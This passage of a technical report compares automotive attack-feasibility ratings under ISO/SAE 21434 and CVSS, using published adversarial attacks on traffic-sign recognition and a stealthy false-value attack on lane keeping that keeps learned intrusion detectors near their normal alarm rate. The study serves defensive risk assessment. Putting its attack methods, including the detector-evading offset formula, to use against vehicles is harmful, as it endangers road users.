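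Both methods start from the attack vector, but only CVSS then lowers E for every other obstacle, so it usually gives the lower rating. For network, adjacent and physical access, the attack-vector rating is the highest that CVSS allows. Because both methods depend on the same judgement about access, their agreement is weak evidence that a rating is right.

In 12 of the 48 cases, the ratings differ by two or more levels, which counts as a contradiction. Seven of these are network attacks and five are adjacent attacks. The methods can also rank two attacks in opposite orders. For example, one attacker might need an administrator's account on an internet-connected control unit, while another can exploit a local flaw without an account. With low complexity and no user interaction, the first attack scores 1.23 under CVSS and the second 2.52. CVSS therefore rates the network attack low and the local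 attack medium, while the attack-vector method rates the network attack high and the local attack low.

The count gives every combination equal weight, but some are more common than others in real attacks. Many evasion attacks need no account on the vehicle. Among the 12 non-physical combinations that require no privileges, the methods agree on 5 and differ by two levels on only one, a network attack with high complexity and required user interaction. Most of the large differences occur when the attacker needs an account, which is more likely when the attacker has to get into a manufacturer's servers to steal a model or change training data.

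The weights for privileges also depend on whether an attack affects anything beyond the part it exploits. CVSS calls this a change of scope, and FIRST defines it as an effect on a component under a different security authority. An attack that enters through the entertainment system and reaches the brakes could qualify. When the scope changes, low privileges have a weight of 0.68 instead of 0.62, and high privileges 0.50 instead of 0.27. With these weights, the two methods agree on 23 combinations instead of 20. A network attack with low complexity, low privileges and no interaction rises from 2.84 to 3.11, which changes its rating from medium to high. An engineer who applies the CVSS method therefore has to decide which weights to use.

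### Which vector a roadside pattern has

The attack vector was given in the calculations so far, but it is unclear for a printed pattern stuck on a road sign. The attacker touches neither the car nor its network, and the camera reads the pattern only when the car drives past. None of FIRST's four definitions covers this case.

**Network** is the easiest to rule out. It applies when an attacker can reach a component over a network from at least one network away, or even from anywhere on the internet. A camera that captures an image of a sign does not receive the pattern over a network.

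**Physical** fits poorly, even though the attacker has to stand in front of the sign, because FIRST's definition requires the attacker to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable component". The vulnerable component is the camera system with its neural network, and the sign is not part of it. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, collects the definitions on its page *Attack Vector*. The newest wording there replaces "component" with "system", but even this wider term hardly covers a sign that belongs to the road authority. If the attacker stuck the same pattern on the camera's lens, the vector would clearly be physical.

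**Local** partly fits because it covers components that an attack does not reach through a network. But it also requires the attacker to have a way to read, write or execute something on the system, or to rely on another person to perform the necessary action. FIRST's example of the second case is a user who opens a malicious document. Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* explains that version 3 counts attacks through files as local even when the attacker is far away, and calls this one of the version's bigger problems. A roadside pattern resembles such a file because the attacker prepares the input and leaves before the victim's system processes it.

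**Adjacent** describes attacks from within a limited area, such as Bluetooth range. A pattern doesn't fit this category, although it also works only near the car. The definition requires the component to communicate over a network and the protocol to limit the distance, whereas a camera's range depends on its lens and the light. FIRST widened the category in version 3.1 because of uncertainty about private and other restricted networks, according to the *User Guide*, so the change doesn't extend it to sensors.

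The examples in Annex G don't settle the question either, because they are connections and ports, such as a cellular link, a Bluetooth interface and USB storage, and none is a sensor that observes its surroundings. The standard and CVSS can differ even on an ordinary USB port. Annex G lists USB storage under local access, while FIRST lists attacks that read a computer's memory directly through a USB port under physical access.

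Ebrahimi and colleagues mention painted traffic signs as a way to harm road users and advise analysts to treat the environment as a medium for attacks. Their case study covers only remote attacks, which they define as network and adjacent, but its entry points include the lidar sensor (which measures distances with laser light) and the satellite navigation receiver. This suggests that they consider attacks through sensors remote, although the example they rate concerns Wi-Fi.

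The table below is an illustrative calculation of how the choice of vector affects the rating, assuming the attacker never needs privileges. High complexity fits a pattern that works only in certain light or from certain angles, and low complexity fits one that works on almost every pass.

| Vector chosen | Attack-vector method | CVSS, high complexity, no interaction | CVSS, high complexity, interaction required | CVSS, low complexity, no interaction |
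| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Very low | 0.52, very low | 0.38, very low | 0.91, very low |
| Local | Low | 1.44, low | 1.05, very low | 2.52, medium |
| Adjacent | Medium | 1.62, low | 1.18, low | 2.84, medium |

Under the attack-vector method, the three readings give three different ratings, so two engineers rating the same sticker can be two levels apart. For a severe impact, the risk value in the example matrix is 2, 3 or 4, depending on the reading. CVSS is less sensitive to the choice between local and adjacent because their weights are close. If no user interaction is required, the two choices give the same rating.

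FIRST bases the user interaction metric on whether a person other than the attacker must take some action before the attack can succeed. Here, somebody has to drive the car past the sign. An engineer who uses the comparison with a malicious document to support the local reading should also set user interaction to required, even if the driver is only using the car normally, because that comparison depends on a person opening the document. With high complexity, E is then 1.048, just below the bound of 1.05, and the rating falls from low to very low.

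Of the three readings, physical has the least support in the definitions, although engineers may be most likely to choose it. Pavlitska and colleagues rated a crafted object in the scene as medium, citing "physical access", but under the Annex G mapping, physical access would make the rating very low. Local is closest to FIRST's wording if the analyst accepts the comparison with a file. Adjacent fits the purpose of the metric better, because anybody who can walk up to the sign can attempt the attack, while the effect is limited to cars that pass it. A manufacturer that wants consistent ratings has to choose one reading for all attacks through sensors and record the reason.

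### Older and newer versions of CVSS

Other versions of CVSS divide access differently. Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel (2023), in *STRIDE threat model-based framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of modern vehicles*, applied a framework based on ISO/SAE 21434 to driver-assistance functions such as lane keeping and rated feasibility with CVSS version 2.0. That version has no separate category for physical access. Its local category covers both physical access and an account on the system, according to the definitions collected by CERT/CC. An attack through a debug port therefore has the same vector as an attack by a logged-in user, while Annex G places them one level apart.

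Version 4.0 appeared in 2023, two years after the standard, and changed more than the weights. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five exploitability metrics instead of four:

| Metric | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | network, adjacent, local, physical | unchanged |
| Attack complexity | low, high | low, high, with a narrower meaning |
| Attack requirements | no such metric | none, present |
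| Privileges required | none, low, high | unchanged |
| User interaction | none, required | none, passive, active |

The new attack requirements metric would make it easier to describe a roadside pattern. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library, quotes a definition of them as conditions that an attack depends on and that arise naturally from how the system is deployed and used. Attack complexity now covers defences built to stop attacks. Sunlight and viewing angle would count as attack requirements, and a filter that removes suspicious patterns from the image would count as attack complexity. Version 3.1 combines the two in one metric, so adding such a filter may not change the rating if complexity was already high.

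Splitting user interaction into passive and active also helps. A driver who passes a sign would plausibly count as passive, and one who has to confirm a message on the screen as active. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also lists the removal of scope, which simplifies scoring because analysts no longer have to choose between two sets of weights for privileges.

The Annex G formula has no direct counterpart in CVSS 4.0. Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* describes the new scoring model as based on macro vectors, which are groups of similar metric combinations. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4.0 specification, combines the attack vector, privileges and user interaction into one of three levels. An attack is in the top level if it works over a network without privileges or user interaction. It is in the bottom level if it needs physical access, or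 if it does not work over a network and needs both privileges and user interaction. All other attacks are in the middle level. Complexity and attack requirements form a separate group with two levels. A software module documented on MetaCPAN accordingly returns separate severity levels for a flaw's exploitability and its complexity.

These levels can't replace E in Annex G without a new mapping, because there are only three levels for four ratings and they leave out complexity. They would, however, remove one disagreement about the roadside pattern. Since the attacker needs no privileges, the pattern is in the middle level whether its vector is local or adjacent. Physical access would still put it in the lowest level.

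For now, a company that uses the CVSS method has to keep using version 3.1. Röttgermann and colleagues see the main advantage of CVSS as its common use in vulnerability databases, which lets engineers take existing ratings from them. Radical Notion reports that version 3.1 is still common in these databases. If a database or supplier provides only a version 4.0 rating, an engineer can convert passive and active user interaction to "required" and treat an attack requirement as high attack complexity. The engineer also has to judge scope separately before using the formula, since version 4.0 doesn't record it.

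## Whether analysts and scales agree on one attack

Two methods can give the same attack different ratings, and so can two analysts using the same method. The calculations so far mostly compared methods. Disagreement between analysts matters as much, because a method can only separate easy attacks from hard ones if its ratings depend more on the attack than on who rates it. If two engineers apply the attack-potential method to the same sticker attack and one rates its feasibility high and the other low, their company learns little from comparing either rating with a CVSS rating.

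### Three methods applied to a car window

Powley, of Coventry University, compared the three methods on the draft of ISO/SAE 21434, before the standard was published in 2021. According to Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Powley found the methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable, so a company that picks the wrong one may base its decisions on misleading ratings. *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434*, by the same three researchers, adds that Powley thinks research is still needed to find out which method comes closest to the real feasibility of attacks. The three describe Powley's work as a study of the rating methods in general and do not mention machine learning.

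An example from Costantino and colleagues illustrates such a disagreement. They analysed the control unit of a car's electric window. The unit lowers the glass if a sensor measures a closing force above 100 newtons, for instance because a hand is in the way. An attacker who disables this function could cause a severe injury. One attack path goes through the car's network connection and another through the diagnostic (OBD) port in the cabin.

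Costantino and colleagues rated both paths with the attack-potential method only. The following table is an illustrative calculation that applies all three methods. It uses their factor levels with the Annex G points:

- **Network path:** up to six months (17), proficient attacker (3), restricted knowledge (3), moderate window of opportunity (4), specialised equipment (4).
- **Port path:** up to one week (1), proficient attacker (3), restricted knowledge (3), difficult window of opportunity (10), standard equipment (0).

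The CVSS calculation assumes high attack complexity for the network path, low attack complexity for the port path, and no required privileges or user interaction for either.

| Attack path | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 31, very low | 2.22, medium | High |
| Diagnostic port | 17, medium | 0.91, very low | Very low |

The attack potential method rates the port path as easier than the network path, while the other two methods rate it as harder because they give all physical access a very low feasibility rating. The ratings of the network path are at opposite ends of the scale. Powley's conclusion holds at least for this pair of paths.

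### Where analysts differ

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes their first months of working with the standard at a tier 1 supplier, a company that delivers parts directly to carmakers. According to Breier and Hou's summary, the paper criticises the attack-potential method for producing inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. The window of opportunity is a particular source of disagreement. Greiner and colleagues therefore propose modified scales. Their practical experience shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

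The effect of a disagreement about the window of opportunity depends on the other four factors. Suppose two analysts agree on those, but one assumes an attacker with a spare control unit (unlimited, 0) and the other a stranger at a parked car (difficult, 10). Their ratings match only if the other factors total 3 points or less, or 25 or more. If the total is 10 to 13 or 15 to 19, their ratings are two levels apart.

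Kamtam and colleagues tried to replace the analyst's judgement of the window of opportunity with a simulation. Breier and Hou report that Kamtam's group found this factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. This is plausible, since an owner in a garage and a hacker with a permanent connection both have unlimited access. With a simulation, two analysts who enter the same assumptions get the same result. For a sticker on a sign, they could simulate how many cars of the targeted type pass before a road worker removes it. They would still have to agree on the traffic and on how often somebody inspects the sign, but they can look up or measure those numbers, which is easier than checking whether a window is "moderate".

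Analysts can also differ in which attacks they think to rate. Costantino and colleagues constructed a case in which two manufacturers assess the same tyre-pressure monitoring system. Manufacturer A considers only attacks that alter, forge or replay messages, and arrives at a minor risk. Manufacturer B also considers eavesdropping and arrives at a major risk. Both could comply with the standard, which sets no threshold for either. The case is invented and uses TVRA, a risk method from telecommunications, so it doesn't show how often this happens with Annex G. But the same can easily happen with a neural network if an analyst doesn't think of model extraction and so never rates it.

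There is some evidence from real analysts in hazard analysis, the safety counterpart of a TARA, which deals with accidents instead of attackers. A workshop by Khastgir and colleagues, cited in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025), showed that the experts' experience and cultural biases influenced the results. Röttgermann and colleagues likewise expect different experts to choose different attack feasibility levels, and they think a numerical scoring system cannot remove that uncertainty.

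### When everybody agrees on the wrong rating

Analysts can agree on a rating that is inaccurate. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) argue in *PSP Framework* that the feasibility models in ISO/SAE 21434 come from information technology (IT) and give misleading results for parts of the car that are far removed from IT. Their main example is reprogramming an engine control unit. This usually takes physical access, so the attack-vector method rates its feasibility very low. But the typical attacker is the owner, or a workshop acting for the owner, with unlimited time and free access to the car. The method would rate a network attack high, even though attacking the unit remotely is difficult if it doesn't receive updates over the air.

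Oberti and colleagues propose to correct the ratings with data from social media. Their program searches Twitter for hashtags such as #chiptuning and #dpfdelete (removing a diesel particulate filter) and uses the number of posts, views and interactions to estimate how popular an attack is. It then adjusts the attack-vector ratings for attacks that the vehicle's owner approves of, but not for attacks by outsiders, because criminals rarely advertise their attacks.

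Oberti and colleagues also calculate how much an attack is worth. For excavators in Europe, they estimated 1,406 potential buyers of a device that disables the particulate filter, at an average price of €360, for a market of €506,160 a year. The seller keeps €310 per device after costs. With three competing sellers, each could spend up to 1,406 × 310 / 3, or about €145,000, on developing the attack before making a loss. They conclude that the manufacturer's protection should withstand an investment of that size.

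This is a useful estimate of motive, which the attack-potential method leaves out. But it measures demand, which can be high for a difficult attack and low for an easy one. The work is a proof of concept, and Oberti and colleagues did not compare its ratings with those of a panel of analysts. The adjusted ratings depend on settings that someone has to choose, and they changed when the researchers limited the search to recent posts. The researchers also describe the weights in the standard as fixed, although Annex G offers them only as examples.

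The approach would not help much with attacks on neural networks, because car owners have a reason to discuss engine tuning online but hardly any reason to make their own car miss a stop sign.

Two teams have also published different attack-vector levels for the diagnostic port. Costantino and colleagues treat it as direct physical access, while Oberti and colleagues call reprogramming through the port a local attack. Changing the level from physical to local raises the rating from very low to low under the attack-vector method, and from very low to medium under CVSS if the other metrics are set to the values easiest for the attacker. The attack-vector method requires only one judgement, so analysts have fewer opportunities to disagree, but any disagreement changes the rating.

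### One attack on four point scales

Two analysts may agree on every factor level and still get different ratings, because published analyses assign different points to the levels. Costantino and colleagues write that they followed Annex G's guidelines, but they give each factor 1 to 4 points. On their scale, a sum of up to 5 means high feasibility, 6 to 10 medium, 11 to 15 low and 16 to 20 very low.

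Other versions change only the points for elapsed time. One is the EVITA scale mentioned above, which gives 10 points for up to six months. Abouelnaga and Jakobs present it as EVITA's scale, but a reader could mistake it for the Annex G table because the points for the other factors are the same. Röttgermann and colleagues print a table that they attribute to ISO/SAE 21434. It gives 0 points for up to one week, 1 for up to one month, 4 for up to six months, 10 for up to three years and 19 for up to ten years.

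The next table compares the four scales on the two window attacks and the sticker example from the attack-potential method above, in which an expert develops a sticker in three months and a follower prints it in an afternoon. The factor levels are the same in every column. Costantino and colleagues published the two window ratings in the first column, and the other sums are illustrative calculations.

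| Attack path | 1-to-4 scale | Annex G (six months = 17) | EVITA (six months = 10) | Röttgermann and colleagues (six months = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window, network | 12, low | 31, very low | 24, low | 18, medium |
| Window, diagnostic port | 10, medium | 17, medium | 17, medium | 16, medium |
| Sticker, first attacker | 10, medium | 24, low | 17, medium | 11, high |
| Sticker, follower | 6, medium | 1, high | 1, high | 1, high |

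The network attack and the first attacker's sticker attack each get three different ratings across the four scales, even though the assumptions about each attack stay the same. Both take one to six months, the range where the scales differ most. The port attack takes no more than a week and rates medium on all four scales.

The scales also differ in whether they separate the attacker who invents the sticker from the one who only prints it. Their ratings are two levels apart under Annex G and one level apart under EVITA. Both attackers rate medium on the 1-to-4 scale, and both rate high on the scale that gives only 4 points for six months.

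The problem with the 1-to-4 scale is that an attack rates high only if every factor is at its easiest level. A high rating allows at most 5 points, and each of the five factors adds at least 1. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations therefore rates high, compared with 153 of 1,280 under Annex G. The sticker follower does not rate high because the window of opportunity is easy rather than unlimited.

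Better points may not solve the problem entirely. Schröder and Breier used several separate indicators to measure the effort of attacking machine learning models in automated driving. According to Breier and Hou, they concluded that a single value cannot express this effort. A company can partly allow for this by recording the factor levels along with the rating, so that another analyst can recalculate the sum with different points or dispute a particular level.

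### Tables, reference values and calibration

A defender of the attack-potential method could reply that analysts disagree because they lack guidance, and that more detailed tables and worked examples would bring their ratings closer together. Costantino and colleagues similarly recommend guidelines for the TARA as a whole, with thresholds for each vehicle domain, such as the chassis or the powertrain.

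Breier and Hou's reference values for hardware attacks are a good model for such guidance because they are based on published attacks. Breier and Hou cite, for example, a voltage glitching study in which obtaining a complete firmware image took about three days. An analyst who disagrees with a value can check the study behind it. A similar table for neural networks would need frequent updates, but it could list how long researchers needed to develop a working sticker, what equipment they used and how much they knew about the model.

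Reference values can also hide differences between products. ThreatSurf, a method for automated assessment, has ready-made ratings for common attack steps. Breier and Hou report that it always assigns bespoke equipment and a difficult window of opportunity to a hardware attack that extracts firmware or keys from a security module. The feasibility rating is then very low however well the module is protected, so all analysts who use the method agree on it.

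Another option is to calculate elapsed time, which analysts find difficult to estimate, from the other ratings. Röttgermann and colleagues set it to half the sum of the other four factors. They use this to compare attack potential with the HEAVENS threat levels and report that the ratings match in 189 of 256 combinations and never differ by more than one level. The second claim is wrong by their own tables. An expert (6) with restricted knowledge (3), an easy window (1) and bespoke equipment (7) has 17 points, and elapsed time adds 8.5. The total of 25.5 means very low feasibility, but the same levels give 6 points in HEAVENS, which they translate as medium, two levels higher. The formula also works poorly for a sticker attack. The first attacker's expertise and easy window add up to 7 points, so elapsed time would score 3.5 even if the work took three years.

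TARA 2.0, by Benyahya and colleagues, extends the standard's procedure for highly automated vehicles. They found that six of the seven TARA steps they examined depend on expert opinion, and they try to make this dependence visible. For each attack path, the experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on how certain they are, whether others reviewed the analysis, whether they used measurable tools, and how impartial they are. The average of these scores is an "objectivity index", which appears alongside impact and feasibility in a three-dimensional chart. The index doesn't change the feasibility rating, but it indicates how much confidence the experts have in it.

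The researchers tried the procedure on the computer that controls a driverless shuttle. A software tool proposed 550 threats, which they reduced to 40 scenarios, partly by removing threats that existing protection could handle adequately. Deciding which threats to remove took expert judgement, so the analysis still depended on the people using the tool. For both attack paths they describe in detail, they set peer review to 1 because several experts had taken part, and impartiality to 0.5 because the experts included carmakers.

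The index is a useful record of how a rating came about, but it does not measure agreement. Several experts can take part in an analysis and still disagree about the window of opportunity, and an overconfident expert raises the index. Benyahya and colleagues did not have separate groups rate the same attack. To find out whether guidance or calibration reduces disagreement, two groups would have to rate the same attack paths independently, before and after receiving it, and compare the levels they chose for each factor.

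## Evasion attacks under the three methods

Researchers have tried evasion attacks on production cars, so many factor levels can come from experiments instead of assumptions. Three cases cover the main kinds of access. In the first, an attacker puts up a printed copy of a known pattern beside a road, and a production car misreads it. In the second, an attacker with full access to one perception model calculates a new pattern for that model. In the third, an attacker sends false values over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects the control units inside the car, and a learned intrusion detector classifies them as normal traffic. The attack-potential rating of the third case is a published result. The other ratings are illustrative calculations from the Annex G values.

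### From laboratory signs to production cars

Most early experiments attacked research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recogniser. Its altered speed limit signs, made without access to the recogniser's internals, consistently misled a car in real driving. Other experiments changed the light or the road instead of the sign. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a round mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. They also describe a pattern resembling dirt on the road that made an automated lane-centring system steer left.

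Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well published attacks work on cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four cars from popular US brands, of the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which hide a sign from the recogniser. For each attack, they optimised patterns on two publicly available detection models, stuck them on a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, and drove the cars past at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Only one car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model. They made three drives for each combination.

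| Attack | Success on other research models, as first published | Combinations that fooled a production car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked on all three drives, and both hid the STOP sign from the same car. The other 28 never worked. Published success rates predicted these results poorly, since the attack with the highest rate failed on every car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the commercial sign recognisers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

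Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

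They turned this into a calculation. The approach to the sign is divided into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and f is the share of camera frames in a stretch on which the attack works:

Hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the attack works on half the frames in each of five stretches, it hides a sign on 3 percent of approaches but makes one appear on 97 percent. Wang and colleagues applied the formula for hiding a sign to printed patterns they had filmed outdoors and run through the same research models used to design them. The success rate fell from 56.8 percent of frames to 6.6 percent of approaches for RP2, from 47.5 to 5.2 percent for FTE, and from 87.1 to 45.1 percent for SIB.

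The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it overstates how hard hiding a sign is if a pattern tends to work on every stretch or on none. Memory also can't explain all the failed road attacks. The car that did not remember signs still resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that an attack fooled did remember them.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used the easier direction. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to create pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that a recogniser classifies as traffic signs. They optimised the pictures on a single public model, YOLO v5, and drove two production cars past them ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign on 97 percent of the drives.

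In Ma and colleagues' tests with research models, the imitation STOP sign worked on 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 percent at night. The imitation speed limit sign worked on more than 96 percent in all light conditions. On the production cars, success meant the false sign appeared on a display. They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for the imitation STOP sign in all ten runs. The road tests therefore cover an attack path only up to the false reading, and the rest of the path depends on how the car or driver responds.

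### A known pattern beside the road

The attacker in the first case is a follower. Ma and colleagues announced that they would publish their code and all the pictures they had generated, so the follower would need to do very little work.

| Factor | Level and points | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one day, 0 | Printing a file and putting it up takes hours |
| Specialist expertise | layman, 0 | The picture needs no changes |
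| Knowledge of the item | public, 0 | The patterns fooled production cars whose models the researchers did not know |
| Window of opportunity | easy, 1 | The attacker needs a few minutes at a public road |
| Equipment | standard, 0 | A print shop is enough |

The sum is 1, so the rating is high. The window of opportunity is the factor most open to dispute. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, point out that an attacker has to know which road the victim will take. The picture may also have to stay up for days, and it could attract attention. When Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 people, only 21 percent mistook the DiffSign picture for a real sign, and only 41 percent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. But an attacker could carry the picture anywhere on the back of a car or on a T-shirt. Even if the window were rated difficult (10), the sum would be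 10 and the rating would still be high.

Some published attacks have to be rebuilt before they can be used. No code was available for RP2, SIB or FTE, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three from the papers and consult the original researchers. An attacker who can do this is an expert (6) by the smart-card guide's definition. If the work takes up to a month (4), the sum is 11 and the rating is still high. If it takes longer, the sum is 24 and the rating is low.

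For the other two methods, the calculation uses the reading closest to FIRST's definitions, which is local access with user interaction required. The attack-vector rating is then low. For CVSS, the attacker needs no privileges, and a success rate of 97 percent justifies low complexity:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

This rating is also low, two levels below the attack potential rating. If the engineer chooses adjacent access and no user interaction, both ratings rise to medium and the contradiction disappears. Pavlitska and colleagues also gave a sticker a medium rating because of physical proximity. But proximity isn't much of an obstacle on a public road, and the experiments support the high rating better, as long as the pattern works on the car in question.

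### A pattern optimised on one model

In the second case, the attacker has the target model's parameters and uses them to calculate a pattern. The calculation is quick. Ma and colleagues needed 27 minutes for a DiffSign picture, and on the same hardware SIB took 47 minutes and FTE 63. Most of the work is setting up the attack, photographing the surroundings, printing and testing. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how long these steps took, so the elapsed time level below is an assumption.

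| Factor | Level and points | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one month, 4 | Under an hour of optimisation, plus several weeks of preparation and road tests |
| Specialist expertise | expert, 6 | The attacker implements an attack from its published description |
| Knowledge of the item | confidential, 7 | Only the manufacturer's perception team has the parameters |
| Window of opportunity | easy, 1 | The attacker puts up the pattern in the same way as a known one |
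| Equipment | standard, 0 | One graphics card and a printer are enough |

The sum is 18, so the rating is medium. An attack on a public model would differ only in the knowledge factor, but it would score 11 and rate high. Marchiori and colleagues reviewed the assumptions behind 14 evasion attacks and consider full access to the model unrealistic in many cases, because manufacturers guard their architectures closely. Wang and colleagues likewise found no generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial recognisers. Elapsed time affects the sum even more than knowledge does, since a fifth week of work would raise it to 31 and lower the rating to very low.

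The attack-vector method gives this attack the same low rating as the known pattern. Under CVSS, the preparation makes complexity high:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.05

This is just inside the very low band. With adjacent access and no interaction, the rating is low.

It is unclear how much the attacker gains from knowing the model's parameters. Ma and colleagues optimised DiffSign's imitation STOP sign on YOLO v5, where it worked on 92 percent of frames. With six other models, it worked on an average of about 90 percent. Wang and colleagues calculated that RP2 and FTE hid the sign on more approaches with other models (14.5 and 11.0 percent on average) than with the models they were optimised on. Only SIB did much better with the model it was optimised on.

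An attacker who can't get the parameters can therefore start from a public model, which requires no confidential knowledge. The threat scenario takes the rating of its easiest path, so keeping the parameters secret lowers the overall rating only if patterns from public models fail on the car. According to Marchiori and colleagues, such patterns often do worse than simple changes to the input. The 28 failures on production cars support their doubts, but the DiffSign results contradict them. Neither team of testers had the parameters of a production car, so nobody has measured how much the parameters would help an attacker on the road.

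### Camera attacks rated by attack potential

Kühr and colleagues rated 38 attacks on vehicle cameras and image processing. For access to the model, they gave 0 points to black-box attacks, 5 to grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows part of the system, and 11 to white-box attacks. Annex G has no level worth 5 points, and it assigns 11 points to strictly confidential information. A white-box attack that needs a proficient attacker (3 points) therefore scores at least 14 and can't receive a high feasibility rating, even if the model is public.

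This scale gives similar results for the two roadside patterns. The DiffSign pictures worked at distances of up to 30 metres, which Kühr and colleagues count as an unlimited window of opportunity (0). The known pattern scores 0 points and gets a high rating. The white-box pattern scores 11 points for knowledge and 6 for expertise, and its total of 17 gives it a medium rating.

The following table counts their risk ratings by the layer of the camera system where an attack takes effect. They call risk values of 1 and 2 low, 3 medium, and 4 and 5 high.

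| Layer | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical world (objects and light in front of the camera) | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensor (lens and image chip) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Data preparation (processing of the raw image) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Application (recognition and planning software) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 12 | 13 |

Kühr and colleagues deliberately left out most general work on adversarial patterns, so the even spread across the three groups doesn't mean that a third of all camera attacks are dangerous. The physical-world attacks are more informative, since their ratings depended mostly on how much the attacker must know about the model. All five high-risk attacks in that layer are black-box, and all six low-risk ones are white-box.

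The easiest attacks with a serious impact use light. One blinds the camera with a strong beam, and another uses a laser beam to make the recogniser misclassify an object. Both are black-box attacks that work from several metres away with standard equipment and little expertise. Each would score 1 point if a layman could carry it out and 4 if it needed a proficient attacker. Neither requires an optimised pattern, so a manufacturer that protects only against such patterns would miss both.

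SIB is a good test of the points for knowledge because Kühr and colleagues rated it in their survey and Wang and colleagues tried it on cars. Kühr and colleagues give it 11 points as a white-box attack and 4 for specialised equipment, a total of 15 before expertise is counted. Its low feasibility puts it in the low-risk group. In the road tests, a SIB pattern optimised on a public model hid a STOP sign on every drive, although Wang and colleagues knew nothing about the car's own model. The survey's rating reflects how the original researchers developed the attack, but an attacker who uses a substitute model needs much less knowledge.

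The survey's scale for the window of opportunity also reverses the order of the attack-vector method. Kühr and colleagues give remote attacks 10 points, as many as attacks from less than 10 centimetres away, while the attack-vector method rates network access as the easiest kind. They do this because the remote attacks they reviewed change images inside the vehicle's software, which the attacker first has to break into. But breaking in is a separate step that requires its own time and expertise, and a fixed 10 points can't reflect how hard it is.

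### Evading a learned intrusion detector

In the third case, the attacker has access to the in-vehicle network. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026), at Ohio State University, simulated an attack on lane keeping in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*. The attacker sits between the sensor that measures the car's distance from the lane centre and the steering control unit, and can replace the measured value. Intrusion detectors, most of them neural networks trained on normal traffic, monitor the messages and raise an alarm when the values are inconsistent with each other.

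The attacker starts by recording normal traffic. From the recording, the attacker fits a statistical model that predicts the next distance value from the last 40 distance values, steering commands and yaw rates (how fast the car is turning). The attacker then determines the prediction error that only 1 percent of normal samples exceed, called τ. In the simulation it was about 0.139 metres. During the attack, the control unit receives

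false value = predicted value ± 8 × τ × r

where r rises gradually from 0 to 1. The final offset is 8 × 0.139, or about 1.1 metres. Because it grows slowly and the values continue to follow the car's normal motion, the control unit's filter accepts it as a real change of position. The lane-keeping function then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist and drives the car out of its lane.

The car moved up to 1.25 metres off its intended course, although it had only 0.9 metres of room on each side. It spent 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds outside the lane. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed had set each detector to raise an alarm on 1 percent of normal samples. During the attack, the five learned detectors raised alarms on 1.6 to 2.4 percent of samples. Two simpler monitors, one for unusual filter errors and one for missing messages, stayed below 1 percent.

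They compared this attacker with a privileged one who knows the vehicle's dynamics and the filter's settings. The privileged attacker achieved practically the same displacement and alarm rates. The attack-potential ratings differ by two levels:

| Factor | Attacker with recorded traffic only | Attacker with privileged knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one week, 1 | up to one month, 4 |
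| Specialist expertise | proficient, 3 | expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public, 0 | confidential, 7 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate, 4 | moderate, 4 |
| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 |
| Sum and rating | 8, high | 21, low |

Knowledge accounts for only 7 of the 13 points. If the attacker without privileged knowledge also needed an expert and up to a month, the sum would be 14 and the rating medium. The lower values are plausible for someone repeating the attack, because the method is standard statistics and Mairaj ud din and Ahmed have published their implementation. These values are less plausible for the person who first designs the attack.

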